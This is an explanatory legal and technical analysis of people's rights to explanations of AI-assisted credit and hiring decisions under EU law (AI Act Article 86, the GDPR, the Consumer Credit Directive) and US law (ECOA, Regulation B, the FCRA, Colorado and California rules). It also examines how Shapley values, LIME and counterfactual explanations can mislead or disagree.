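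The right to an explanation applies only if the deployer took the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. Recital 171 of the AI Act narrows this to decisions that rest mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner read the article more widely, as covering in principle any use of a system that by its nature can materially influence the result. If an officer gives the score as much weight as the applicant's bank statements, whether the bank owes an explanation depends on which reading applies.

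Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except safety components in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Besides hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, the list includes software that decides on admission to schools and universities, sets prices for life and health insurance, or ranks emergency calls by urgency. Annex III does not cover AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a regulated product. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI medical device therefore usually has no right under Article 86, although the AI Act treats many such devices as high-risk.

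Lawyers disagree about whether people lose the right to an explanation when Article 6(3) takes a tool out of the high-risk class. Wendehorst and Dorffner think they do if the provider has validly classified the tool as not high-risk. But Wendehorst and Dorffner do not accept that a deployer can buy a high-risk system and then refuse an explanation because it used the system only for preparatory work, since any employer could then avoid the duty by making that claim.

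According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, most legal writers think Article 86 of the AI Act applies only when a decision affects the person negatively. On this view, someone who was granted a loan cannot use it to ask about their score. A refused applicant can use it without first proving a violation, because the applicant's own view of the harm counts.

The deployer must give such a person "clear and meaningful explanations" of what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. To explain the system's role, the bank would have to tell our applicant that a model produced a score, that the bank normally lends to applicants who score 580 or more, and that an officer saw the score and was free to depart from it. The main elements of the decision cover more than the AI output, so if the officer also worried about the applicant's short employment contract, the bank would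 have to mention that too.

It is less clear whether the bank must explain how the model arrived at 540. Article 86 has no equivalent of the GDPR's "logic involved", which could have settled the question. A bank could argue that the score and the cut-off were the main elements of its decision and that it has now disclosed both. The applicant probably has the better argument, because Recital 171 requires an explanation that people can use to exercise their rights, and the two numbers alone are of little use for that.

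EU or national law can make exceptions to Article 86, for instance to protect police investigations. The article also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere, so if a computer refuses a loan with no human involved, the applicant has to rely on the GDPR.

A person can also use the right only if they know that the deployer used AI. Article 26(11) requires the deployer to tell them, and it covers more decisions than Article 86 does. If the deployer doesn't, the applicant may only suspect that AI was used. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that a company should have to give some account of how it reached the decision if there are objective signs that it used AI, such as AI use being common in its industry.

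### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably doesn't help anyone yet. Article 113 makes the AI Act apply from that date, with some exceptions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed those exceptions and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The starting date of 2 August 2026 given in a consumer manual by the Sozialministerium (2025), Austria's social affairs ministry, is therefore still formally correct.

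But the right applies only if there is a "high-risk AI system", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The provision that makes the uses in Annex III high-risk therefore has no effect until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists credit scoring.

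Article 111(2) seems to defeat this reply. As amended, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date of 2 December 2027 only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. Every scoring model that banks use today falls into this group. A court could disagree, but on the most natural reading, Article 86 cannot apply to any system before that date.

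Article 111(2) will continue to limit the right afterwards. If a bank keeps using its 2026 scoring model with the design unchanged, it will still owe no explanation under Article 86 in 2029. Under the amendment's preamble, a provider that lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling identical units without new obligations. The reach of the right will therefore depend heavily on whether retraining a model on fresh data counts as a significant change of design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

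### Borrowers have a separate right

Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, applies when the assessment of a consumer loan applicant's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. It isn't limited to assessments based "solely" on such processing, so it applies even if a loan officer signed the refusal, however carefully the officer read the file.

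The borrower can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The borrower can also give their own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive calls all of this "human intervention", which suggests that an automatic reply from the same software would not be enough. Lenders must tell borrowers about this right. When they reject an application, they must inform the borrower without delay, mention the automated processing, explain how to contest the decision, and refer the borrower to debt advice where relevant.

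The directive also restricts what lenders may take into account, which makes the explanation more useful. They must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the borrower's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use health records or other sensitive data, use data from social networks, or rely exclusively on the borrower's credit history. If an explanation shows that an applicant's social media posts lowered the score, the applicant can point to a breach without having to argue that the model was unfair.

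The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a country is late, a borrower generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private bank. Mortgages fall under separate rules. Within those limits, the directive's right to an explanation is the most useful one EU borrowers currently have, because it covers more decisions than the GDPR and requires more detail than Article 86.

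### How much does Article 86 add?

Sceptics think Article 86 adds little. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, welcomes the right but expects it to have limited practical effect, because it is secondary to the GDPR's right and covers only high-risk systems. Wendehorst and Dorffner concede that SCHUFA removed much of the need for it. The Court extended Article 22 to scores that a bank relies on heavily, which brought many refusals signed by a person under the GDPR.

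Article 86 matters for decisions that Article 22 does not cover. Before SCHUFA, many lawyers thought that Article 22 did not apply if a human properly examined each case, even if automation bias meant that the human nearly always agreed with the machine. Parliament deliberately drafted Article 86 more widely. Wendehorst and Dorffner also argue that we can't assume the legislator enacted a rule that adds nothing, so the phrase "on the basis of" in Article 86 must cover more decisions than Article 22 does. That argument is not very strong, because Parliament proposed the right six months before SCHUFA and the judgment may have made it redundant. The plain wording is a better reason for the wider reading, because a recruiter who reads an application with the AI ranking beside it decides partly on the basis of that ranking.

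The table applies the three rights to some typical refusals, assuming that Article 86 is fully in effect and that the system is not old enough to be exempt.

| Decision | GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a consumer loan and nobody looks at it | Yes | Yes | Adds almost nothing |
| A loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and refuses | Probably not | Yes | Adds little |
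| A recruiter reads an application and its AI ranking, then rejects it | Probably not | No | Yes, unless the ranking hardly counted |
| A university employee studies an applicant's file and AI assessment, then rejects the applicant | Probably not | No | Yes, unless the assessment hardly counted |
| A doctor refuses a treatment after consulting an AI medical device | Probably not | No | Usually not |

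Article 86 would make a real difference to people in the third and fourth rows, and in similar cases in insurance and public benefits. They can't tell from outside how closely a human looked at their case, so they need an explanation even though a human was involved. An honest account of the AI system's role would show them, and would let them find out whether the much stronger protections of Article 22 applied all along. Wendehorst and Dorffner likewise think that learning the system's role is valuable mainly because it helps people judge what legal remedies they have. Article 86 is worth having for this reason, so it is regrettable that it will start so late and exempt so many existing systems.

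### What a good answer could look like

The letter below is an illustration, not an official template. It replies to our loan applicant and is meant to satisfy all three laws. The Consumer Credit Directive requires the notice of automated processing and the offer of a review. It also requires lenders to explain the risks of automated processing, so the letter includes a sentence on how many borrowers repay. The paragraph on the officer would satisfy Article 86, and the list of data and the two alternative scores follow from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. All the figures are invented, and a real letter would comply only if its figures were true.

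> You applied to us for a loan of €8,000 on 24 November 2026. We have decided not to grant it. If you are having trouble with debts, the advice service on the enclosed sheet can help you free of charge. We used automated processing to assess your application. A computer model, which we buy from a software company, gave you a score of 540. We normally lend from 580. A loan officer saw your score and could have departed from it, but relied mainly on it and refused the loan. The model used your monthly income (€2,100), your existing debts (€9,400), your payment history and the other items on the enclosed list. Without the two payments you missed in March and April 2026, your score would have been 590, which is above our usual minimum. With them, you would have needed about €1,000 more income a month to reach 580. The model compares you with past borrowers, so it can be wrong about you. About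 one in five borrowers with a score below 580 did not repay, while the other four did. If any of your data are wrong, you can tell us, and we will correct them and calculate the score again. You can also tell us anything else you want us to consider and ask us to review the assessment and the decision. An employee who had no part in the refusal, and who has the authority to reverse it, will carry out the review. If you think this explanation is incomplete or untrue, you can complain to the data protection authority.

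## What reasons must American lenders and employers give, and how are they worked out?

American lenders had to give refused applicants reasons long before the GDPR. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age, and in 1976 Congress added a duty to give reasons. Congress expected this duty to make discrimination harder and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve before applying again. The duty applies whether the refusal came from a loan officer, a paper scorecard or a neural network, so nobody has to establish how much AI contributed.

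### Who gets a notice, and when

Lenders give their reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, sets its contents. A lender takes adverse action when it refuses credit on roughly the terms requested, closes a customer's account or worsens its terms, or declines to raise a credit limit. If it offers $5,000 to someone who asked for $8,000, it owes the notice only if the applicant doesn't accept the offer.

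The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that an application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. A lender that has enough information to decide can't give "incomplete application" as its reason merely because one item was missing. The notice can either state the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. If the notice doesn't state the reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

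The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate notice, which lenders usually put in the same letter. The requirement applies to anyone, including an employer, insurer or landlord, who turns a person down partly or wholly because of a report from a consumer reporting agency. The notice must name the agency and tell the person how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If a credit score contributed to the decision, the notice must also give the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

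These key factors explain the agency's score, but ECOA requires the reasons for the lender's decision. The CFPB warns that the key factors do not satisfy that requirement. A statement that the lender consulted a credit report does not satisfy it either. If the lender refuses the loan because the report shows unpaid debts, the letter has to mention those debts.

### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires lenders to give specific principal reasons. It does not accept two common answers, that the lender applied its internal standards or policies and that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Every refusal follows from the lender's standards in some way, so the first answer would be equally true of an applicant with no income and one whose file contains the debt of someone with the same name. Because the second answer is also insufficient, a lender can't send our loan applicant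 a letter saying only "Your score was 540 and we lend from 580." A European bank might argue that these two numbers satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act, but an American bank can't argue that they satisfy ECOA.

A specific reason can also mislead. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled against General Motors' lending arm, which had told a rejected car loan applicant that their credit references were insufficient. This suggested that the applicant had listed too few references, but the lender had objected to their credit history.

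Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but its commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so lenders normally list up to four. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". But a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

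The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with a person's judgment. If the bank refuses our applicant because 540 is too low, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the loan officer then refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. Some lenders also have a grey band of scores that neither pass nor fail, and an officer reviews those applications. If the lender refuses one of them, the letter must draw on both the score and the officer's review.

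### Two reference groups and one scorecard

Few applicants are perfect on every factor, so a lender with fifty factors needs a way to pick the four that mattered most. The commentary accepts comparing the applicant with either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. For each factor, the lender subtracts the applicant's points from the group's average, then lists the factors with the largest shortfalls.

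Suppose a lender uses only two factors, monthly income in thousands of dollars and years at the current address:

score = 2 × income + 3 × years at address

The pass mark is 20. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month and has lived at the same address for two years scores 8 + 6 = 14, so the lender refuses. Applicants who barely passed earn an average of $4,000 a month and have lived at their address for an average of four years. The averages for all applicants are $8,000 a month and three years.

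| | Points for income | Points for years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Average of those who just passed | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of all applicants | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 8 | 3 | 11 |

The applicant lost points only on years at address when compared with people who narrowly passed, so the lender gives that reason in its letter. The main reason would be income if the lender compared the applicant with all applicants. Both letters are lawful, although the model, the applicant and the refusal are the same, and the commentary does not require the lender to say which group it used.

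The difference matters to an applicant who wants to reapply. Someone told "length of residence" may put off moving, while someone told "income" may look for a better-paid job. Either would work, because the applicant is six points short and can gain them with two more years at the address or another $3,000 a month.

The group that just passed seems the better choice for this purpose, since its members show what it takes to get the loan, but its averages can obscure the different ways they qualified. Suppose half of them have an income of 1 and six years at their address, and the other half have an income of 7 and two years. Everyone in the group scores exactly 20, and the averages are 4 and 4, as in the table. The letter would then cite the applicant's two years at the address, although half of the people who just passed had also been at theirs for only two years. A counterfactual explanation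 listing both ways to reach 20 points would be more useful than either letter, but Regulation B doesn't require one.

### From scorecards to machine learning

The commentary's method assumes that each factor has its own points. In a machine-learned model, this is often untrue because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. A short credit history may lower the score a lot if the applicant also has large debts, and hardly at all otherwise. Many lenders that use such models divide the score among the factors with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint project among its members. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, a widely used way of applying them to machine learning.

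The calculation starts from a baseline, such as the average applicant or a group of approved ones. It changes the baseline's factors to the applicant's values one at a time and records how far each change moves the score. Since the result can depend on the order of the changes, it does this for every possible order and takes the average. For factor *i*, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

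Here *N* is the set of all *n* factors, and *S* is any set of factors that leaves out *i*. The term *v(S)* is the model's average score when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The expression in square brackets is the change in that score when factor *i* also changes from its baseline value to the applicant's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*.

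Suppose the lender's model gives four extra points to anyone who has both an income of at least 6 and at least four years at their address. The baseline is a single approved customer with an income of 6 and four years at their address, who scores 12 + 12 + 4 = 28. Our applicant still scores 14, so the calculation has to account for the 14-point difference.

| Order of the changes | Points lost through income | Points lost through years at address |
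|---|---|---|
| Income first | 8 | 6 |
| Years at address first | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 8 |

The four extra points are lost when the first factor changes, whichever it is, so the average splits that loss equally between the two. The Shapley values are −6 for income and −8 for years at address, which add up to the whole difference of 14. Fifty factors give more than a quadrillion sets *S*, so software estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

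For an ordinary scorecard, Shapley values equal the shortfalls in the commentary's method with a minus sign added. For the original scorecard, they are 0 and −6 if the baseline is the group that just passed, and −8 and −3 if it is all applicants. This match is a good argument that using Shapley values is lawful, because the commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either approved method. It also means the choice of baseline matters as much as before. A lender that uses its best customers as the baseline will get different reasons, which may not resemble those from either approved method.

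Lenders also have to decide how to fill in the factors that have not switched yet. The simplest method is to take them from any of the baseline people, but the model may then have to score an impossible person, with the applicant's two years of credit history and someone else's twenty-year-old mortgage. To avoid this, the lender can borrow values only from baseline people who resemble the applicant on the factors that have already switched. But then a factor that the model ignores can receive a nonzero Shapley value because it is correlated with one that the model uses. A lender that put this factor in the letter would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored. The first method therefore fits Regulation B better, even though it can produce impossible people.

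Finally, someone has to turn the numbers into readable phrases, known as reason codes. Suppose income has a value of −10, and the model records missed payments in three columns: the number in the past year (−8), the number in the past five years (−7) and the time since the last one (−6). Income comes first if the lender ranks each column separately, but missed payments come first, at −21, if it adds their three columns together. Adding them is more sensible here, because the applicant thinks of missed payments as one problem, and separate entries would use up three of the four reasons.

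### Federal law gives rejected job applicants much less

No general federal law requires American employers to tell applicants why they were rejected. The FCRA helps if the employer uses a report from a consumer reporting agency, such as a background check. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must send them a copy and a summary of their rights, so they can dispute errors while the job is still open. Job applicants are better off than borrowers in this respect, because a lender can refuse a loan before explaining why.

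But the FCRA doesn't require employers to give their principal reasons. Suppose an employer uses only its own software and the applicants' CVs to rank 500 applications, and nobody reads 450 of them. There is usually no consumer report in such a case, so the FCRA requires no notice. Those 450 applicants would learn only that they didn't get the job. The new state rules make the most difference to people in this position.

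### Colorado's disclosure and correction rights

Once it takes effect, Colorado's statute will apply to both borrowers and job applicants when a covered tool "materially influences" a decision. Deployers must give notice before they use such a tool, but a prominent public notice, for example beside the application form, is enough. After an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data used. Staney reports that under the rules adopted in November, the deployer has 15 days to answer a request for these details.

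The statute doesn't explicitly require the deployer to give principal reasons. The Attorney General's office added that requirement in the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The office revised the rules before adopting them, so the details below may differ from the adopted text.

The draft borrowed heavily from Regulation B. It required deployers to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. As under Regulation B, citing "internal standards or policies" was insufficient. "Credit score and length of employment" was specific enough. If one fact led to automatic rejection, such as an income above a grant programme's limit of $75,000, the disclosure had to name it. In the draft's example for employers, a software developer is refused a promotion after an automated system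 and two human reviewers assess her. The employer could comply by describing the roles of the system and the reviewers and naming her performance scores for the past six years and her technical assessment score as the principal reasons.

The draft required more than Regulation B in two ways. First, if a reason was an inference about the person, the disclosure had to identify the inference and the data behind it. An employer whose tool guessed applicants' socioeconomic status from their job history and location would have had to tell them so. Few employers would want to disclose this, and some would probably remove the inference from the tool. Second, if a reason was a risk score, the disclosure had to state the score and the data behind it. A landlord who charged a tenant a double deposit would have had to write, for instance, that the tenant scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage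 because of their rental history and credit score.

Colorado's right to have data corrected doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, so our loan applicant can dispute a debt that belongs to someone with the same name but can't demand that the bank change its score of 540. Correcting the debt doesn't automatically reverse the refusal, so the applicant should also request human review and reconsideration, which the bank, as deployer, must offer to the extent commercially reasonable.

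Deployers do not have to disclose trade secrets, but they must tell the applicant if they withhold something for that reason. Unlike under the GDPR, the deployer decides what to withhold, and the applicant has no new right to sue over it. Most healthcare providers are exempt from these duties, and insurers that already follow the state's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant.

### California puts more of the information before the decision

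In California, a business must give its notice before or when it collects the personal information the tool will process. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the notice must explain which categories of information affect the output, whether the output is the only factor, what part a human plays, and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. A job applicant can therefore learn about the ranking before sending in a CV, and can still choose the alternative if the employer has to offer one.

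After the decision, the person can request information about it, including the tool's purpose, how it processed their data, its output for them, and how the business used that output. One of the 450 applicants could learn that the tool ranked them 310th and that nobody read past number 50. A Californian has to know about this right and make a request, whereas Regulation B requires a lender to send reasons or an offer to provide them. Californians also have a general right to correct their personal information, though the new regulations don't mention it in connection with automated decisions.

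Businesses must also let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn it. An employer need not offer either option if it uses the tool solely to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Ranking applicants by expected job performance fits this exception well, so many rejected applicants will have only the right of access.

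Borrowers will get even less from the California rules. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. The exemption applies to most of what a bank collects from a consumer who applies for a loan. The federal adverse action notice remains the main source of reasons for these borrowers.

### The dispute over Colorado's drafts

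AFSA, a trade association for consumer lenders, called the Colorado statute's requirements "substantially broader than analogous frameworks" in its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Pre-Rulemaking Comments* (2026) and asked the state to avoid duplication. The statute already avoids much of it by letting a lender send only a federal notice, provided that notice also contains what Colorado requires. For a refused loan, this mostly means adding a short statement about the tool and a link to further information and the person's rights.

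The objection is stronger for decisions that don't trigger a federal notice. The August draft gave the example of a bank that uses a tool to decide which overdue credit card accounts to send to a collection agency. The bank would have to write a new letter for each one. But these customers receive no reasons now, so the letter wouldn't duplicate anything.

Business groups from technology, banking and other industries also objected to the tight schedule on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Department of Law had answered earlier complaints by saying that the Attorney General would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that such a statement binds no one and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. The statute offers firmer protection, since a company normally has 60 days to fix a violation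 after the Attorney General notifies it, if the Attorney General thinks a fix is possible. A company could rewrite a letter in that time, but it may not be able to replace a tool whose provider can't supply the reasons.

The October draft also required deployers to name their sources of personal data, including data brokers, schools and former employers, and presumed that deployers knew where their vendors got the data. Crenshaw wanted categories such as "public records" to suffice, and argued that the statute would not mention categories if every source had to be named. That reading is strained, because the statute lists "types, categories, and sources" separately. Names are also much more useful to the applicant. If a data broker has attributed a namesake's debt to the applicant, the applicant needs to know which broker, or the same debt will turn up in the next application. Crenshaw's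 fallback proposal, that deployers should name only their direct source, is more reasonable. The applicant could then ask that source where it got the data.

Crenshaw also objected to disclosing scores and rankings, arguing that people could use them to reverse-engineer a model. This is possible in principle. A simple scorecard that multiplies each of fifty factors by a weight and adds a constant has 51 unknown numbers, so someone with the data and scores of 51 sufficiently different applicants could work out the formula. A complex model would require far more applicants. But a single applicant receives only one score, and since 2011 federal law has required lenders to disclose the credit scores behind refusals, which has not put credit scoring companies out of business. The risk seems to justify measures against collecting scores in bulk, but not withholding an applicant's own score.

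Civil-society groups thought the drafts asked for too little, and counsel for EPIC testified at the October hearing. In a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, argued that a right to human review must let people identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them, as well as invite them to appeal. Thornhill therefore asked for reasons specific to each decision.

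The August draft accepted reasons such as "length of employment" without requiring the value the tool had used. Under that standard, the applicant whose two-column CV the hiring tool misread, missing ten years of experience, could be told only that the principal reason was "work experience". The applicant would probably conclude that someone else had more. If the letter said "work experience: 2 years", the applicant would see the mistake at once. Regulation B has the same weakness, since it lets a lender write "length of residence" without stating the length it used. Adding the value would take a company very little extra work, because the tool must already have it to compute the score, and it would reveal nothing about the weights.

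## Do explanations of AI outputs show how the output was reached?

American lenders must give reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored, and the EU's Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. Both duties assume that somebody can find out why a model returned a score of 540. Anyone with the table of points can work this out for a simple scorecard, but for a complex model the bank has to rely on a post-hoc explanation or, more recently, on a language model that writes the reasons. With either method, the applicant can receive a convincing letter about factors that had little to do with the score.

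### How a local approximation can mislead

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations all rely on software that runs the model on altered copies of the applicant's data and records how much the score changes.

The result can depend heavily on how large the changes are. Suppose the bank's model subtracts 40 points from anyone with more than five credit cards. Our applicant has eight cards and scores 540, and the bank lends from 580. If LIME tries only copies with six to ten cards, the score doesn't change, so the explanation shows no effect from cards. If LIME tries copies with three to thirteen cards and weights them equally, the best-fitting straight line falls by about 4 points per card. The applicant would then expect to gain about 13 points by cancelling three cards, but would actually gain all 40 and secure the loan. Both explanations correctly summarise the copies LIME tried,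 but neither shows the applicant this easiest way to qualify.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) lists the size of this neighbourhood among the settings that change a LIME explanation. Researchers have proposed principled ways to choose this size, but none of the laws described so far prescribes one.

Some of the altered copies may also describe people who could not exist. The provider has little reason to check the model's scores for these copies, because they never affect a real decision, but the scores help determine the explanation the applicant receives.

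Even a perfect explanation of a model covers only the information the model is given. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a medical model that is given a patient's age and blood pressure but not their smoking habits. An explanation may identify age as the main factor in a diagnosis even though smoking caused the disease. The explanation describes the model accurately, but a patient who takes it as an account of their illness will draw the wrong conclusion.

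### Explanation methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often seen different methods give different explanations of the same prediction. To measure how common this was, the researchers applied six methods to models trained on several datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants and one of 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes when an input changes slightly.

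For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the German credit data, which has twenty factors instead of seven. But on images, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top features. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

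Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions. Take the scorecard from the American example:

score = 2 × income + 3 × years at address

The refused applicant has an income of 4 (in thousands of dollars a month) and two years at their address, which gives a score of 14 against a pass mark of 20. A gradient method reports 2 for income and 3 for years at address, the points that one more unit of each would add. Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's own value gives 8 and 6, the points that each factor contributes to the score. Years at address ranks first by the first method and income by the second, and both rankings are correct. The law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and a lender could use these methods to justify putting either factor first.

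Pratama and Tseng (2026) found a similar pattern in credit data in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. They built a complex model from 32,581 loan applications and explained it with both SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors but agreed only weakly on the order. American refusal letters usually give no more than four reasons, so the order determines which ones the applicant reads.

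The reasons given for a prediction also depend on which model made it. Using 24 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP explanations of models that made identical predictions. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the models' rankings of the factors had a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Tree-based models mostly agreed with each other but often disagreed with linear ones. In one example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but prior convictions matter most in one and age in the other.

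Both explanations may still be faithful, since two models can reach the same answer by different routes and SHAP may describe both routes correctly. But a provider choosing between two equally accurate models also chooses which reasons thousands of people will receive. The applicants can't know that the other model would have refused them for a different reason.

### Tests of faithfulness also disagree

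It would help if a regulator could test which explanation is most faithful. There are many such tests, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that some common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One test, called sufficiency, keeps only the factors an explanation names and checks whether they reproduce the output. Another, called comprehensiveness, removes those factors and checks how much the output changes.

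The two can conflict. Suppose a bank's model starts everyone at 610. It deducts 60 points if the applicant has a recent default, high debts or both, and 10 points for a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems scores 540. The bank considers two letters, each naming one reason.

| | Letter names the default | Letter names the short history |
|---|---|---|
| Score with only the named problem | 550 | 600 |
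| Score with every problem except the named one | 540 | 550 |

The letter about the default does better in the first row, because the default alone nearly reproduces the 540. The letter about the short history does better in the second row, because removing the default changes nothing while the high debts still trigger the deduction. A letter that named both the default and the debts would do well on both tests, so allowing several reasons solves this particular case.

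A refusal notice based on Shapley values can omit the factors that an applicant would benefit most from correcting. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for writing such notices, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the predicted risk by 4 units, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 units equally between the first two factors, 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the risk by 4 units, more than correcting either listed one. If the entry for credit use is a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would list every factor in this example, but the same problem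 can occur on a larger scale in a model with fifty factors.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that explanations must be faithful, but that faithfulness alone is not enough, and people must decide what else to require based on the explanation's purpose. For refusal notices, they favour comparing the applicant with someone near the pass mark. Arithmetic can't settle whom to compare the applicant with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that even when Shapley values add up exactly to the score difference, they don't show that the lender chose an appropriate reference group.

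### Who picks the explanation?

A developer looking for a bug may find several conflicting explanations annoying, but can also use them as clues. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative setting, because the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it both want the truth. Explaining a refused loan is adversarial, because the bank knows the applicant may use the explanation against it. The bank can also choose the explanation method, the settings, the reference group and the model itself. Each choice may be defensible, so a court would struggle to show that the bank chose badly. Researchers have also shown that explanations can hide a biased rule.

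Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model generally has no unique true reason for an output. This seems right about rankings of factors, since no calculation can settle whether income or debt mattered more when the two interact. But a counterfactual statement such as "With €1,000 more monthly income you would have scored 580" is either true or false, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Counterfactual explanations therefore have a clear advantage as legal evidence.

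The difficulty with counterfactuals is that so many are true. On the scorecard above, the applicant reaches 20 points with an income of 7, with four years at their address, or with an income of 5.5 and three years at their address (11 + 9 = 20). The scorecard has only two factors. On the German credit data, which has twenty, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

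Software usually picks the counterfactual closest to the applicant's real data, so the result depends on how it measures distance. If an applicant needs either $3,000 more income or two more years at the same address, and the software counts in thousands of dollars and years, the address change is closer, at two units rather than three. If it counts months instead of years, the address change becomes 24 units and the income change is closer. An engineer at the provider may have chosen the units without thinking about refusal letters.

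Scoring people on years at their address disadvantages recent immigrants, so a bank's lawyers may prefer rejection letters that cite income. But suppose an applicant has lived at their address for four years and the bank has recorded two. A letter saying that two more years would have been enough exposes the mistake immediately, whereas the applicant will never find out from a letter about income, even though it is just as true.

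Lawmakers could reduce this discretion by requiring lenders to list every change that would have been enough on its own, up to a reasonable number. For the scorecard, the list would be two lines long. It would also need a date, because a counterfactual is reliable only for the model that produced it. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for one kind of model on the German data and tried them on another that had made the same decision, and fewer than half still worked. If an applicant spends two years following the bank's advice, the bank may be using a new model when they reapply.

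### When a language model writes the reasons

A list of Shapley values means little to most applicants, so some developers now have a language model turn it into a readable paragraph. Pratama and Tseng tested this design on their credit model. They gave a small language model the four most influential factors for an applicant, with the direction of each, and told it to write two or three sentences. In the case they audited, the text described three of the four factors as raising the risk, although the attributions had scored them as lowering it.

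Pratama and Tseng partly blame the attributions, because income pushed the risk up for about half of the applicants and down for the others. That isn't obviously a flaw, since a low income should raise the risk and a high one should lower it. This is also a single case, and its language model, with only 2.7 billion parameters, was far weaker than current ones, which would probably copy four directions correctly. Still, their remedy of having software compare the letter with the attributions before the bank sends it is sensible for any model. This catches a letter that contradicts the attributions, but not attributions that misdescribe the credit model.

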